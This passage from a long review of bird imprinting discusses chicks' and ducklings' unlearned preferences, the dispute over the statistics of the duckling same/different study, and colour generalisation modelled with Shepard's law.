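| duck, wings covered | duck, head covered | 11 | 66% | 0.99 |
| polecat, trunk covered | polecat, head covered | 14 | 50% | 0.02 |

The effect size d is the average distance from 50 per cent divided by the spread between chicks, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. The duck result is the most informative, because card covered about the same amount of both ducks and ten of the eleven chicks still ran further towards the one with a visible head. The polecat result is puzzling. Rosa-Salva and colleagues suggest that fear of a predator may have cancelled the attraction of its head. With only 14 birds, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 58 per cent, so they could easily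 have missed a modest preference. McCabe's 2019 review lists the polecat among the animals that inexperienced chicks prefer, but the only evidence for this is the tie from 1988.

The preference for a hen is also fairly weak. Versace, Fracasso and colleagues (2017), in *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, report that group averages in earlier studies ranged from 59 to 73 per cent, and that some chicks preferred the scrambled hen. They tested 91 chicks from three Italian breeds that farmers had raised in the same way but bred separately for at least 18 years. During the first five minutes the chicks preferred the hen, with no significant difference between breeds. Over the next ten minutes, two of the breeds began to run towards the scrambled hen more often, while the third kept its preference to the end of the half-hour test. Perhaps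 some breeds lose interest sooner in a hen that never responds, or are more drawn to something new. Since the breeds had the same upbringing, this difference is probably inherited. The initial preference could also be inherited, even though it did not differ significantly between breeds.

Chicks also seem to respond to pictures of faces. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, gave 40 chicks a choice between a photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled image with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Twenty-nine went to the face first, and on average the chicks spent 71 per cent of their choosing time beside it. Although the review *When shapes are more than shapes* describes these chicks as visually naive, they had hatched in darkness and then lived in lit cages until the test on their second day, seeing white walls and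 food but no faces. The scrambled image also contained no clear object, so the chicks may have preferred the photograph only because it showed one. An earlier experiment makes this less likely, because its chicks preferred simple drawings of faces to other drawings that were just as symmetrical and structured.

### Points of light and moving discs

If someone fixes small lights to the joints of a walking person and films them in the dark, viewers see a person walking, although there are only a dozen or so moving dots on the screen. Psychologists call this pattern biological motion. It allows them to study movement without shape, colour or texture. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, filmed a walking hen and marked her main joints with 13 dots. They then made three other animations from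 the same number of dots:

- In the rigid version, a single frame of the hen turned about a vertical axis like a solid object.
- In the random version, the dots wandered in arbitrary directions at the same average speed.
- In the scrambled version, each dot moved exactly as it did in the hen, but from a starting point one centimetre away from its proper place. People who watch this see some unidentifiable creature.

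Vallortigara and colleagues tested 765 dark-hatched chicks, about 95 for each pair of animations, and gave each chick six minutes in a runway with a screen at either end. The chicks preferred both the walking hen and the scrambled hen to either the rigid or the random dots, and had no preference between the two hens. A walking cat attracted them as much as a walking hen did. Vallortigara and colleagues think that the chicks respond to semi-rigid motion, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart, as two points on the same bone do, while moving relative to the rest. All vertebrates move like this. Because each comparison used so many birds, the lack of preference is harder to attribute to small samples than it was with the polecat.

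Chicks may still be sensitive to more than this. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, showed inexperienced chicks two pairs of point-light hens, one face to face and the other back to back. Females preferred the face-to-face pair, and males had no preference. To tell the pairs apart, a chick must detect something about which way each hen is heading, so the females extract more from the dots than the 2005 results required.

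Inexperienced chicks prefer a disc that changes speed to one that moves steadily, but only for a short period after hatching. *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks* tested this with identical red discs, three centimetres across, on opposite screens. One moved at a steady 4.6 centimetres a second. The other started at 3.4, abruptly sped up to 19.6 for the middle third of its path and then slowed down again, so that both took equally long to cross. According to Versace and Vallortigara, chicks also prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one that moves only when another object hits it. *A spontaneous gravity prior* reports a further preference for things that move upwards. All three kinds of movement suggest an animal, because only animals regularly set off, speed up or climb without a push.

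This research has also produced negative results. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports the finding stated in its title, and *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion* notes that studies disagree about whether chicks prefer fast objects to slow ones. In *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, the researchers expected chicks to favour an object that kept its front facing forwards, but females significantly preferred the alternative, which turned through 90 degrees as it moved. The researchers then noticed that this movement somewhat resembled that of a foot during a step. This resemblance may explain the preference, but they thought of it after seeing the data, and one could find something animal-like in most kinds of movement. It would also help if more laboratories did these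 experiments, since Vallortigara is a co-author of most of the studies described here.

Chicks approach many of these moving objects, but McCabe points out that researchers have yet to establish how far they are looking for a parent rather than food. This is another difficulty with the discs, though not with a stuffed hen, because ducklings peck at objects smaller than a matchbox and the discs are only three centimetres across.

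### Red and large

Some of chicks' preferences have little to do with animals as such. *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects*, for example, reports a preference for hollow objects. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) asked whether simple cues could lead a chick to its mother and away from its siblings. A hen is larger than a chick and, in photographs of wild jungle fowl, has a darker and redder head. The researchers therefore showed chicks one large square on one screen and five small squares with the same total area on the other.

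When all the squares were red, 35 of the 46 chicks that made a choice went to the large one first, and the group spent 67 per cent of its choosing time there. When the squares were yellow, more than a third of the chicks never left the middle of the arena. Of the 40 that left, only 16 went to the large square first, and the group split its time almost evenly. The effect size, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference, was 0.78 for red and 0.45 for yellow. Freeland and colleagues then tested colour against size. Chicks spent 85 per cent of their time with a large red square when the alternative was five small yellow ones, but only 28 per cent with a large yellow square when the small ones were red.

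Colour therefore counted for more than size. Freeland and colleagues had expected chicks to favour the large square whatever its colour, and the yellow result did not bear this out. They could not tell whether the chicks were responding to the hue itself, its brightness or its contrast with the white background, against which yellow is rather faint. (Wang and colleagues have measured these colour preferences in more detail.)

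### Cues rather than a portrait

In experiments so far, chicks have not preferred a hen to a duck or a walking hen to a walking cat, as they should if they had an inborn picture of their mother. They seem to hatch with preferences for a handful of features, such as a head, jointed movement, changes of speed, redness and size, which together pick out something like "large animal". Many creatures besides hens have all of these features.

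A chick cannot tell a hen from a cat by cues that the two share, but this will rarely matter if nearly every large animal near the nest is a hen. The cues only have to steer the chick away from bushes and stones. Such broad cues may not be enough for a bird with no mother to find. Australian brush-turkeys hatch in mounds of rotting leaves and get no care from their parents. Göth and Evans (2004), in *Social responses without early experience*, found that their chicks gather together using rather specific cues, including particular movements and the light their bodies reflect at short wavelengths, and that this seems to depend very little on experience. A brush-turkey has less opportunity to learn what its own kind looks like, which may be why its innate preferences are more specific. This evidence comes from only one species, however.

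It is also unclear whether a chick has anything like a concept of an animal. Versace and Vallortigara suggest that social species may share a "core knowledge system" for social partners, and preferences for faces, jointed movement and self-propelled objects would fit such a system. But they would fit equally well with several separate responses, connected only in that natural selection favoured them all. Bolhuis distinguishes general predispositions, for single features like colour and size, from specific ones, which need a cluster of features, like a head on a neck. Bolhuis thinks different mechanisms probably underlie the two kinds. The general predispositions may be little more than a coarse filter on what the chick sees.

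Specific preferences matter most to the dispute between nativists and empiricists. In the duck experiment, chicks that had never seen a head preferred the duck that differed from the other mainly in having a visible one. This is evidence for a preference quite specific to animals, although it comes from 11 chicks.

### Attending and learning

A chick that accepts any large animal still has to learn which one is its mother. In 1991 the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that two mechanisms are involved, in babies as well as chicks. The first, CONSPEC, contains a very rough description of a face, something like three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background, and directs the young animal's attention to anything that matches. The second, CONLERN, learns the features of the individual that the animal then spends time with.

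A simpler account would have a single mechanism, in which the predisposition acts as a template that limits what a chick can learn. Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn tested this by letting dark-reared chicks develop their preference for the fowl and only then training them on a red box. If the predisposition were a template, the box should have failed to get through. The chicks learned it anyway. In their earlier experiment, the preference for the fowl was stronger a day after training than two hours after it, but the effect of training itself was about the same at both times. The results fit a simple sum:

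preference for the fowl = predisposition at that age + effect of training

Only the first term grew with age, as one would expect if the two came from separate sources.

The best evidence for two mechanisms comes from brain damage. Imprinting depends on a small region in the roof of the forebrain called the intermediate medial mesopallium, or IMM. Chicks that lose it on both sides before training do not come to prefer the object they are trained on, and those that lose it soon afterwards largely forget the object. McCabe describes a survey of several such experiments, in which damage to the IMM abolished learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only partly abolished preferences for a stuffed fowl. Johnson and Horn later explained the difference by showing that chicks without an IMM still developed the predisposition towards the fowl. But when they trained such chicks on one of two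 stuffed hens, the chicks could not tell the familiar hen from the other, although chicks with damage to a different visual area could.

Chicks with this damage can still learn to tell two patterns apart for a puff of warm air, or to perform a task whose reward is a look at the imprinting object, but they seem to lose the ability to recognise what they have seen before. Other findings support the idea that the IMM stores the memory. Imprinting increased the binding of the neurotransmitter glutamate to NMDA receptors in the left IMM by 59 per cent, and blocking these receptors there with a drug prevented chicks from imprinting. Sleep matters too. Experimenters who gently disturbed chicks every half hour for six hours after training found no sign of imprinting the next day. When the disturbances began six hours after training instead, the chicks kept their preference.

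Lesions have impaired learning while sparing the predisposition, but no brain damage had removed the predisposition as of 2011, according to Rosa Salva and colleagues. The predisposition may therefore just be harder to damage, perhaps because more of the brain contributes to it. Newer work suggests which regions may be involved. In *Noncortical coding of biological motion in newborn chicks' brain*, female chicks saw either a point-light animal or a rigid pattern for the first time. The animal produced more activity in the left preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, and the rigid pattern produced more in part of the left amygdala. Both regions belong to a network involved in social behaviour and lie outside the IMM.

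The left IMM seems to hold the imprinting memory for a long time, while the right IMM passes a copy to another, unidentified store within about six hours. In *Functional MRI of imprinting memory*, Behroozi, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024) looked for that store. They imprinted nine chicks on a red light and eight on a blue one for two days, then wrapped the birds in tissue, held them still with modelling clay and scanned their brains while the birds were awake. In the chicks imprinted on red, red light produced more activity than blue in a wide network that included the hippocampus, the striatum and an area often compared to the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Behroozi and colleagues think this network may be the unidentified store.

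In the blue group, which had spent two days with blue, that colour produced no more brain activity than red, while red activated many areas, including the IMM. In a separate behavioural test, chicks tended to prefer red overall, whichever colour they had been raised with. Behroozi and colleagues suggest that the blue group began to imprint on red inside the scanner. But they also found that the response to red did not differ significantly between chicks that had been raised with it and chicks that had not. The network in the red group may therefore reflect a memory of red, a preference for red, or both. Separating the two would require colours that untrained chicks like equally.

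### Newborn babies

Human newborns have similar preferences. Rosa Salva and colleagues showed 13 babies faces and matching scrambled images, using the chicks' pair of images and four others. The babies spent 78 per cent of their looking time on the faces. According to *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*, two-day-old babies prefer a point-light chicken to a rigid moving object but, like the chicks, have no preference between a coherent figure and a scrambled one. In *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, babies looked longer at an object that sped up and then slowed down, as the chicks' disc did, than at one that moved steadily. They showed no such preference when the object slowed down first or changed speed only once.

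The babies in the face experiment were one to five days old and had presumably seen faces for much of that time. The older babies did not prefer faces more strongly than the younger ones, but all of them had had at least a day to learn. Rosa Salva and colleagues argue that fast learning is a less likely explanation because chicks showed the same preference without ever having seen a face. This argument relies on an analogy with an animal that is only distantly related to humans and has different needs. A chick can wander off within days of hatching, so it must quickly attach itself to the right animal, whereas an early interest in faces may help a baby, who cannot move around alone, chiefly by giving its developing brain plenty of faces to learn from. The experiments also measured different behaviour, since the babies looked at the faces and the chicks ran to them. Monkeys are a closer comparison.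 Japanese macaques raised without seeing any faces looked at human and monkey faces for equally long, and at both for longer than at objects. This makes an unlearned bias in babies more plausible, but cannot show how much of a two-day-old's preference comes from it.

### What darkness leaves in

Keeping a chick in the dark prevents only visual experience. The chick has still had whatever experience the egg provides, and it has hatched, moved about and felt an experimenter's hands.

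Chicks develop the preference for the fowl only if they get some stimulation during a sensitive period about a day after hatching. Johnson and Horn's chicks spent two hours in a running wheel, and Rosa-Salva and colleagues played theirs three hours of music in the dark. Handling also works. Bolhuis takes this as a reason to stop sorting the causes of behaviour into innate ones and ones due to experience. The preference does need experience, but neither music nor a running wheel contains any information about what a hen looks like, so the chicks cannot have learned her shape from them. The stimulation seems to trigger a preference whose content comes from somewhere else.

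Darkness may also change the chick. Eggs under a hen get some light whenever she leaves the nest, and recent studies suggest that this light affects how the birds develop. In *Influence of light-exposure during late incubation and early feeding*, published in December 2025, chicks from eggs kept in the light noticed a predator sooner than dark-incubated chicks and went back to pecking sooner afterwards. *Prenatal light exposure affects number sense and the mental number line* compared 50 chicks from eggs lit for the last three days of incubation with 50 from dark eggs, and found differences in how they handled number. A dark-hatched chick therefore differs from an ordinary chick in more than what it has seen. Any preference it shows does not depend on having seen things, but where it shows none, as with the polecat's head, an ordinary chick might still have one.

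## What ducklings learn from a chosen first object

Tests on dark-hatched birds show what attracts a bird before it has seen anything, but they don't show what it learns from the things it then sees. To study that, experimenters choose the bird's first object, leave the bird with it for a while, and then offer a choice between unfamiliar objects. If the bird prefers one, it probably treats that one as more like its first object, which suggests what rule it has learned.

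Any first object fits many rules. If a duckling first follows two red balls moving in a circle, it could learn to follow red things, things that come in twos or things that match each other. The balls fit all of these rules equally well, so seeing them doesn't make any one rule more likely relative to the others. If a later test makes the duckling choose between the rules, its choice must therefore reflect a bias it had before it saw the balls.

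### Same or different

Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, tested whether ducklings could learn a rule about how two objects relate to each other, whatever the objects are. This is harder than recognising something familiar. Honeybees can learn to pick whichever of two patterns matches one they have just seen, but this only requires them to compare a remembered pattern with the ones in front of them. In a relational task, an animal might see two circles and then have to choose two squares over a square and a triangle. None of the new shapes is a circle, so the animal has to remember that the first two shapes were alike. Primates, pigeons, parrots and crows have succeeded at such tasks, often after long training with rewards.

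In the experiment described in Martinho's doctoral thesis, *Ducks and Decussation* (2016), domestic mallard ducklings hatched in the dark and stayed there for about a day. Each then spent an hour in a lit brooder with food, water and up to three other ducklings, which earlier work had found improves imprinting. Next it spent 25 minutes in a small arena where two objects, each five to eight centimetres long, hung just above the floor and circled about twice a minute. After half an hour back in the dark, it spent ten minutes in a larger arena where two new pairs of objects circled opposite each other.

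In the shape experiment, every object was red. Some ducklings trained with two spheres and others with a cone and a cylinder, and both groups then chose between a pair of pyramids and a prism paired with a cube. For the rest, Martinho and Kacelnik swapped the training and test objects. In the colour experiment, every object was a sphere. The two training spheres were either the same colour or different colours, and the test spheres were in colours the duckling had not seen.

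A duckling that had learned to follow red things, spheres, or pairs would have had no reason to prefer either test pair. A general liking for matching objects could not have produced the expected result either, because it would have helped the half of the birds trained on matching pairs and hindered the half trained on mismatched ones.

Martinho and a second scorer, who did not know how the birds had been trained, each counted every duckling's approaches from video. They counted at most one approach to a pair per quarter turn, so that a bird that followed smoothly could get the same score as one that followed in short dashes. Excluding ducklings that made fewer than five approaches removed 25 of the 72 birds in the shape experiment and 14 of the 80 in the colour experiment. A remaining bird counted as preferring a pair if it made more than half its approaches to that pair.

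| Experiment | Ducklings counted | Preferred the trained relation | Expected by chance | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47 | 32 (68%) | 23.5 | 0.019 |
| Colour | 66 | 45 (68%) | 33 | 0.004 |
| Both | 113 | 77 (68%) | 56.5 | 0.00014 |

The last column gives the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if every duckling were equally likely to make either choice. Martinho puts the combined p-value below 0.0001. It is actually about one in 7,000, which is slightly higher, but the difference hardly matters. The University of Oxford's press release *Bird-brained?* (2016) rounded the share of successful ducklings up to about three-quarters. The share was 68 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 59 to 76.

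A result of 68 per cent doesn't mean that 68 per cent of the ducklings learned the relation. If the others chose at random, half of them would have picked the right pair by luck. In that case, only 36 per cent had to learn the relation to produce this result, since 36 plus half of the remaining 64 makes 68. Alternatively, every duckling may have had a weak preference. We can't tell from the totals which of these happened.

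Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, contrast the speed of the ducklings, which had 25 minutes and no reward, with the slow progress of adult animals that work for rewards. Monkeys and pigeons needed 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn "same" and "different" with a set of eight pictures, and they still did no better than chance with new ones. Monkeys did as well with new pictures as with old ones only after training with 128 pictures, and pigeons only after training with 256.

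The ducklings' scores measure something different from those of the monkeys and pigeons. The monkeys and pigeons eventually answered 80 to 85 per cent of trials correctly. The ducklings' 68 per cent is the share of birds that approached the right pair more often than the wrong one, so a bird that made six of its eleven approaches to the right pair counted as a success. The experiment therefore shows that ducklings may pick up a relation very quickly, but not that they grasp it as well as a trained monkey does.

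The psychologist Edward Wasserman, who had studied relational reasoning in crows, wrote that the claim that only humans think about abstract relations "can no longer be supported" (Akpan, 2016, *Ducklings make way for abstract thought, Oxford study finds*). In the press release, Martinho said that a duck changes shape as it swims, spreads its wings or turns, so a duckling that knew its mother only from a single view would soon lose her, and more general features would serve it better. This explains why a duckling should look past small changes in one animal, but it is less clear why it should need a rule about pairs. In the thesis, Martinho and Kacelnik suggest that rules about pairs could also help a duckling recognise its group of siblings, since some broods look more uniform than others.

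In another of Martinho's experiments, ducklings imprinted on an object with one eye covered. When they had to rely on the other eye, they showed no sign of recognising the object for at least three hours. Each of a bird's eyes sends its signals to the opposite half of the brain, and the two halves exchange much less information than a human's do. If both results hold, ducklings can recognise a learned relation in shapes they have never seen, but at first they cannot recognise with one eye what they learned with the other.

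### The dispute over the statistics

In February 2017 *Science*, which had published the experiment, printed two critical comments on it. In *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, Hupé (2017) argued that a more robust analysis of the data cast doubt on the conclusions, and used the case to warn against drawing strong inferences from p-values alone. The reanalysis, which Hupé told Gizmodo had begun as an exercise for a master's course, made chance a much more plausible explanation for the results than the original analysis had.

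The other comment came from Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe, who study animal behaviour in Germany. They looked at individual birds and argued that many ducklings had divided their approaches at random, so their scores were not evidence of real preferences. They also thought that newly hatched ducklings would choose whichever pair was better for their survival.

Langbein and Puppe have a good point about individual birds. The scoring counted any bird that did not split its approaches exactly evenly as having a preference, even if it was wandering about. But wandering birds should have ended up on the right and wrong sides about equally often, pulling the group's result towards 50 per cent, so they cannot explain why it was 68 per cent. The point about survival has a similar weakness. If all ducklings were drawn to the same kind of pair, only those with one kind of training would have looked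 successful. According to the University of Oxford, ducklings did equally well with "same" and "different".

It is harder to dismiss the worry that the result depends on how one counts. Martinho's thesis includes a check in which a duckling needed a clearer margin between the two pairs to count as having a preference:

| Margin required | Shape | Colour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 approaches | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.003 |
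| 10 approaches | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.02 |

With the strictest margin, the colour result is no longer significant. This is partly expected, because a stricter rule leaves fewer birds to count, which makes any effect harder to detect. But if most of the successful ducklings had strongly preferred the right pair, the stricter rule should have weakened the result less. The combined result is still significant, which is fair evidence that training changed some ducklings' choices, but poor evidence of how many ducklings it affected or how strongly.

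Martinho told Gizmodo that the original team was still confident in the result and would soon repeat the experiment, with some changes prompted by the critics. Kacelnik's group later published two papers on related questions, but neither repeated the original test.

### Would variety explain it?

Suppose the effect is real. The ducklings may still have learned something simpler than "same" or "different", such as how varied the things in front of them were. A standard measure of variety is entropy, which in bits is:

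H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of items of each kind. Two identical objects have an entropy of 0 bits, and two different ones have 1 bit. So with only two objects, preferring difference and preferring variety lead to the same choices. Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019), in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, acknowledge this problem and add that a matching pair is more symmetrical than a mismatched one.

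Symmetry would matter if a duckling saw the pair as one object. McCabe describes the training objects this way, as a single stimulus with two halves, and some experiments with chicks make the idea plausible. In one, chicks saw two objects in turn for the same total time, either for seven seconds at a time with eight-second gaps or for half an hour at a time with half-hour gaps. Those that had seen the objects in quick alternation later took longer to learn to tell them apart for food. It seems that young birds tend to group things they see within a few seconds of each other. This could help a chick put together its mother's front and back, and it might also lead a duckling to treat two circling spheres as one symmetrical object.

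Larger groups of objects could help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could train ducklings on four identical objects, then let them choose between a group with three identical objects and one different one (an entropy of 0.81 bits) and a group of four different objects (2 bits). A duckling that had learned to follow objects that are "all the same" should show no preference, because neither group fits that rule. One that had learned to follow groups with little variety should choose the first group.

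Martinho-Truswell and colleagues tested whether ducklings can learn variety itself from single objects. Each face of their cubes had nine coloured squares. A uniform cube had squares of one colour, and a varied cube had squares of five, which gives an entropy of up to about 2.3 bits. Twelve ducklings spent half an hour with each of three varied cubes, twelve did the same with three uniform cubes, and twelve had no training. All of them then chose between a new varied cube and a new uniform one in five short tests.

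In the first test, ten of the twelve ducklings that had trained on varied cubes preferred the varied one (p = 0.039). In a statistical model of all five tests, the estimated chance that a duckling would initially prefer the varied cube was 82 per cent after varied training, 40 per cent after uniform training and 45 per cent without training. These estimates are very uncertain because each group had twelve birds, and the figure for varied training could be anywhere from 55 to 94 per cent. The preference had disappeared by the fifth test, perhaps because the ducklings were starting to imprint on both test cubes.

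Ducklings that had trained on uniform cubes did not differ detectably from untrained ones. Martinho-Truswell and colleagues think that ducklings may be naturally more sensitive to varied objects, and point out that a wild mallard hen is herself a mixture of colours. But the design may have worked against the uniform group. Their test offered a uniform cube in a colour they had never seen and a varied cube that included the three colours they had trained with. Any liking for familiar colours would have pulled them towards the varied cube, and could have hidden a learned preference for uniformity. (Chicks do generalise from one colour to similar ones.)

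The study suggests that ducklings can learn variety and carry it over to new objects, which makes variety a more credible explanation of the 2016 result. It does not settle the matter, because the effect was weaker and worked in only one direction, whereas the earlier ducklings apparently learned both "same" and "different". Whether ducklings learn variety or these relations matters less for the question of bias than for claims about abstract thought. A duckling that generalises by variety still goes beyond the colours and shapes it has seen, even though its training did not require it to.

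### Timing and the pull of a duck's call

Monteiro, Hart and Kacelnik (2021), in *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, looked for a similar ability in hearing. Each sound was two 0.4-second bursts separated by 0.2 or 1.2 seconds of silence. The bursts were either snippets of a mallard hen's call or white noise. Pairs of ducklings spent two hours with a circling loudspeaker that played one of these sounds. After half an hour in the dark, each duckling swam alone for ten minutes in a pool with a different sound coming from each side.

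Some of the 284 ducklings had to choose between two sounds that differed only in the length of the silence. They slightly preferred the length they had heard before, but not reliably enough for Monteiro and colleagues to claim that ducklings imprint on timing. The preference was strongest in ducklings trained with duck calls, possibly because they paid more attention to the calls. The lengths tested may also have been a poor choice, since nobody knows which ones a day-old duckling can easily tell apart.

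In the clearest result, ducklings choosing between a loudspeaker playing a duck call and one playing noise preferred the call on average, even after two hours of training with the noise. Monteiro and colleagues call this preference innate, although the ducklings had been exposed to sound in the egg.

### Mallard, redhead and pintail

In most of these experiments, ducklings have to tell apart things that look very different to a human. In nature, a duckling may need to tell its mother from other brown ducks on the same marsh. In *Development of visual species identification in ducklings*, Johnston and Gottlieb (1981) complained that after 45 years of research nobody had checked whether imprinting on boxes and balls was a good model of that task.

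The models were stuffed hens of three species (mallard, redhead and pintail), a red-and-white striped box, and a green ball. At a day old, each domestic mallard duckling had 20 minutes to follow one model around an arena while a loudspeaker inside the model played a mallard hen's call. At two days old, and again twelve hours later, the duckling could follow either the familiar model or a different one, both now silent.

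| Trained with | Alternative in the test | Preferred the familiar model? |
|---|---|---|
| mallard | redhead | no |
| redhead | mallard | no |
| mallard | pintail | yes |
| pintail | mallard | no |
| mallard | red box | yes |
| red box | mallard | yes |
| red box | green ball | yes |
| green ball | red box | yes |

Training worked in every test that included a box or ball, but in only one of the four that paired two hens. Johnston and Gottlieb then tried to explain the failures. They ruled out domestication because ducklings with wild fathers also preferred the mallard to the pintail but not to the redhead. More exposure also failed to make ducklings prefer the mallard to the redhead. Fifteen ducklings lived with the mallard model for their first day and then followed it for 20 minutes, and another fourteen followed it for 80 minutes with rests in between. In the group that had lived with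 the model, eight of the thirteen ducklings that showed a preference in the first test chose the redhead.

Ducklings trained with the mallard preferred it to the pintail, so they could tell the two hens apart. Those trained with the pintail presumably could as well, yet they accepted either hen. One possible reason is a slight bias towards mallards, which would add to the effect of mallard training and cancel the effect of pintail training. The same reasoning applies to chicks that slightly prefer red to yellow. Johnston and Gottlieb tested untrained ducklings for such a bias and found no clear preference between the two hens. They allowed that they might have missed a very subtle one, especially as the models in that test stood still.

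Johnston and Gottlieb also suggested an evolutionary explanation. Mallards and pintails nest in similar places at similar times of year, while redheads nest over water and later in spring. Mallard ducklings may therefore have had more need to tell their mothers from pintails than from redheads. The researchers admitted that little was known about how often ducklings meet hens of other species, and that this idea did not explain why the birds took so readily to a red box.

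Choice tests are also hard to interpret because a bird may recognise its first object and still go to the other one. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that chicks sometimes prefer unfamiliar patterns even after three days of imprinting. A tie between the mallard and the redhead could mean that the ducklings saw no difference, that they noticed one but had no preference, or that some preferred the familiar hen while others preferred the unfamiliar one.

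Later work found that ducklings do prefer the mallard to the redhead if they grew up with other ducklings and actively followed the mallard model, as Dyer, Lickliter and Gottlieb (1989) report in *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings*. Dyer and colleagues then tested whether following the model was necessary. Ducklings lived with a stuffed mallard hen and seven siblings for one, two or three days without a chance to follow her. In a later choice test they largely ignored her. Ducklings that lived alone with the hen ignored her too, so distraction by siblings does not explain the result. When the alternative was a group of stuffed ducklings, they preferred those to the hen.

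Dyer and colleagues concluded that mallard ducklings do not visually imprint on their mother until they leave the nest and start to follow her. This fits most of what Johnston and Gottlieb had found, since most of their ducklings followed the model but lived alone in boxes. The fifteen that lived with the model are harder to explain, because they shared their first day with four other ducklings and then followed the hen, but still showed no preference. A 1987 paper by Lickliter and Gottlieb, which Martinho cites, reported that time with siblings after training consolidates a duckling's attachment to the hen. The fifteen lived alone from the end of training until the tests, so they may have lost their companions too early.

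A duckling seems to learn only coarse features at first. After 20 minutes with a stuffed mallard hen, it has learned enough to reject a red box but not a stuffed redhead hen, as if it had learned to follow brown, duck-shaped things. In the same-different experiment, the difference between a matching pair of pyramids and a mismatched pair in the same red is abstract but also very easy to see. A duckling could notice such a difference within half an hour and still need days of company and exercise before it cared about the markings that distinguish species.

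### What came before the first object

In all these experiments the experimenter controlled the training, and different training led to different choices, which shows that the birds learned something. But the training did not determine how they extended what they learned to new objects. Training with two red spheres does not by itself explain a preference for two red pyramids, so if ducklings have such a preference, they must have been biased towards relations, variety or symmetry before they saw the spheres.

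The bias could still have come from several places. It might be genetic, perhaps because ducklings that generalised in this way lost their mothers less often. Activity in the developing brain before hatching, such as retinal waves, might also produce it. It could also come partly from what the ducklings saw, since Martinho and Kacelnik's ducklings had spent an hour in the light with up to three others before they saw the spheres. Seeing nearly identical siblings could teach a duckling that the things worth following look alike, or at least that it is worth noticing whether they do.

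An untrained control group does not solve this problem. The control ducklings in the cube experiment spent the same hour in the light as the trained birds, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the cubes but not of that hour. Wright and Kelly suggest other comparison groups, such as ducklings that imprint on a single object or on a real duck and later learn "same" and "different" for rewards. These groups could show whether training with pairs has a lasting effect on how a duck learns relations, but they also would not explain why a day-old bird is ready to notice relations.

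To find out, an experimenter would have to vary what happens to the duckling before training, for example by keeping some birds alone in the dark until they meet the spheres. But experimenters include the hour of light and company because it makes ducklings imprint better. If isolated ducklings failed the test, it would be hard to tell whether they lacked the bias or had not imprinted.

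## Colour imprinting in chicks, modelled as the updating of a prior

The ducklings in the same-different experiment seem to have had some bias before they saw the spheres, but nobody knows how strong it was, because their choices showed only the combined effect of bias and training. With colour, researchers can measure the two separately. They can order colours along a line, see which ones untrained chicks favour, imprint other chicks on one colour, and measure how far the attachment extends to similar colours. Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, did this with nearly 600 chicks and wrote equations in which imprinting updates a prior.

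### What an unbiased chick would do

To recognise biased generalisation, one has to know what the unbiased kind would look like. Wang and colleagues took their standard from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that all creatures generalise by the same law. How far a learned response carries over from one thing to another depends, on this view, on how far apart the two are in "psychological space", a map on which things that seem alike lie close together. The law usually takes this form:

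generalisation = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance on the map and k sets how steeply the response falls. If the response falls to half at one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter at two and an eighth at three. This curve is called a generalisation gradient. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) describes the law as intended for intelligent beings anywhere in the universe, and researchers have applied it to mammals, birds, fish, amphibians and insects.

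Shepard derived the curve from a problem animals might face. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and finds it good. Other berries of the same kind should be good too, but the animal doesn't know how much that kind varies. If the kind covers a stretch of the map four units long, and the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in it, then a berry one unit away has a three in four chance of being inside the stretch. A berry three units away has a one in four chance. The animal doesn't know how long the stretch is, so it has to average these chances over many possible lengths. The average falls steeply with distance at first, then more gently. According to Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, the result depends very little on how probable the animal thinks each length is. If it assumes as little as possible about the lengths, the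 curve is exactly exponential.

An animal that generalises like this assumes that kinds occupy connected stretches of the map, so it is not a blank slate. Wang and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only that the animal does not favour any particular part of the map.

This predicts that a chick should always prefer the colour it imprinted on, and by a wider margin the more the alternative differs. It also predicts symmetrical results. Because the distance between red and yellow is the same in both directions, a chick imprinted on red should prefer red to yellow as strongly as a chick imprinted on yellow prefers yellow to red. Neither prediction depends on the exact shape of the curve, which can vary with the test procedure. In *Is Generalization General?*, Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026) taught people about two shades of grey, either as signs of an outcome or as members of a category.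 They found that differences in test procedure largely explained why the two kinds of task usually produce differently shaped curves.

### One day with a coloured disc

The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then moved alone into a white-walled cage with a computer screen at either end. Over 16 hours, a moving disc five centimetres across appeared on one of the screens. The next day both screens showed discs, one in the familiar colour and the other in one of eight alternatives from the same range. One range ran from red through orange to yellow, and the other from blue through turquoise to green. A camera tracked how long each chick spent near each screen. The six groups behaved very differently:

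| Imprinted on | Chicks | Choices the next day |
|---|---|---|
| red | 48 | clear gradient, but they preferred a slightly different red to their own |
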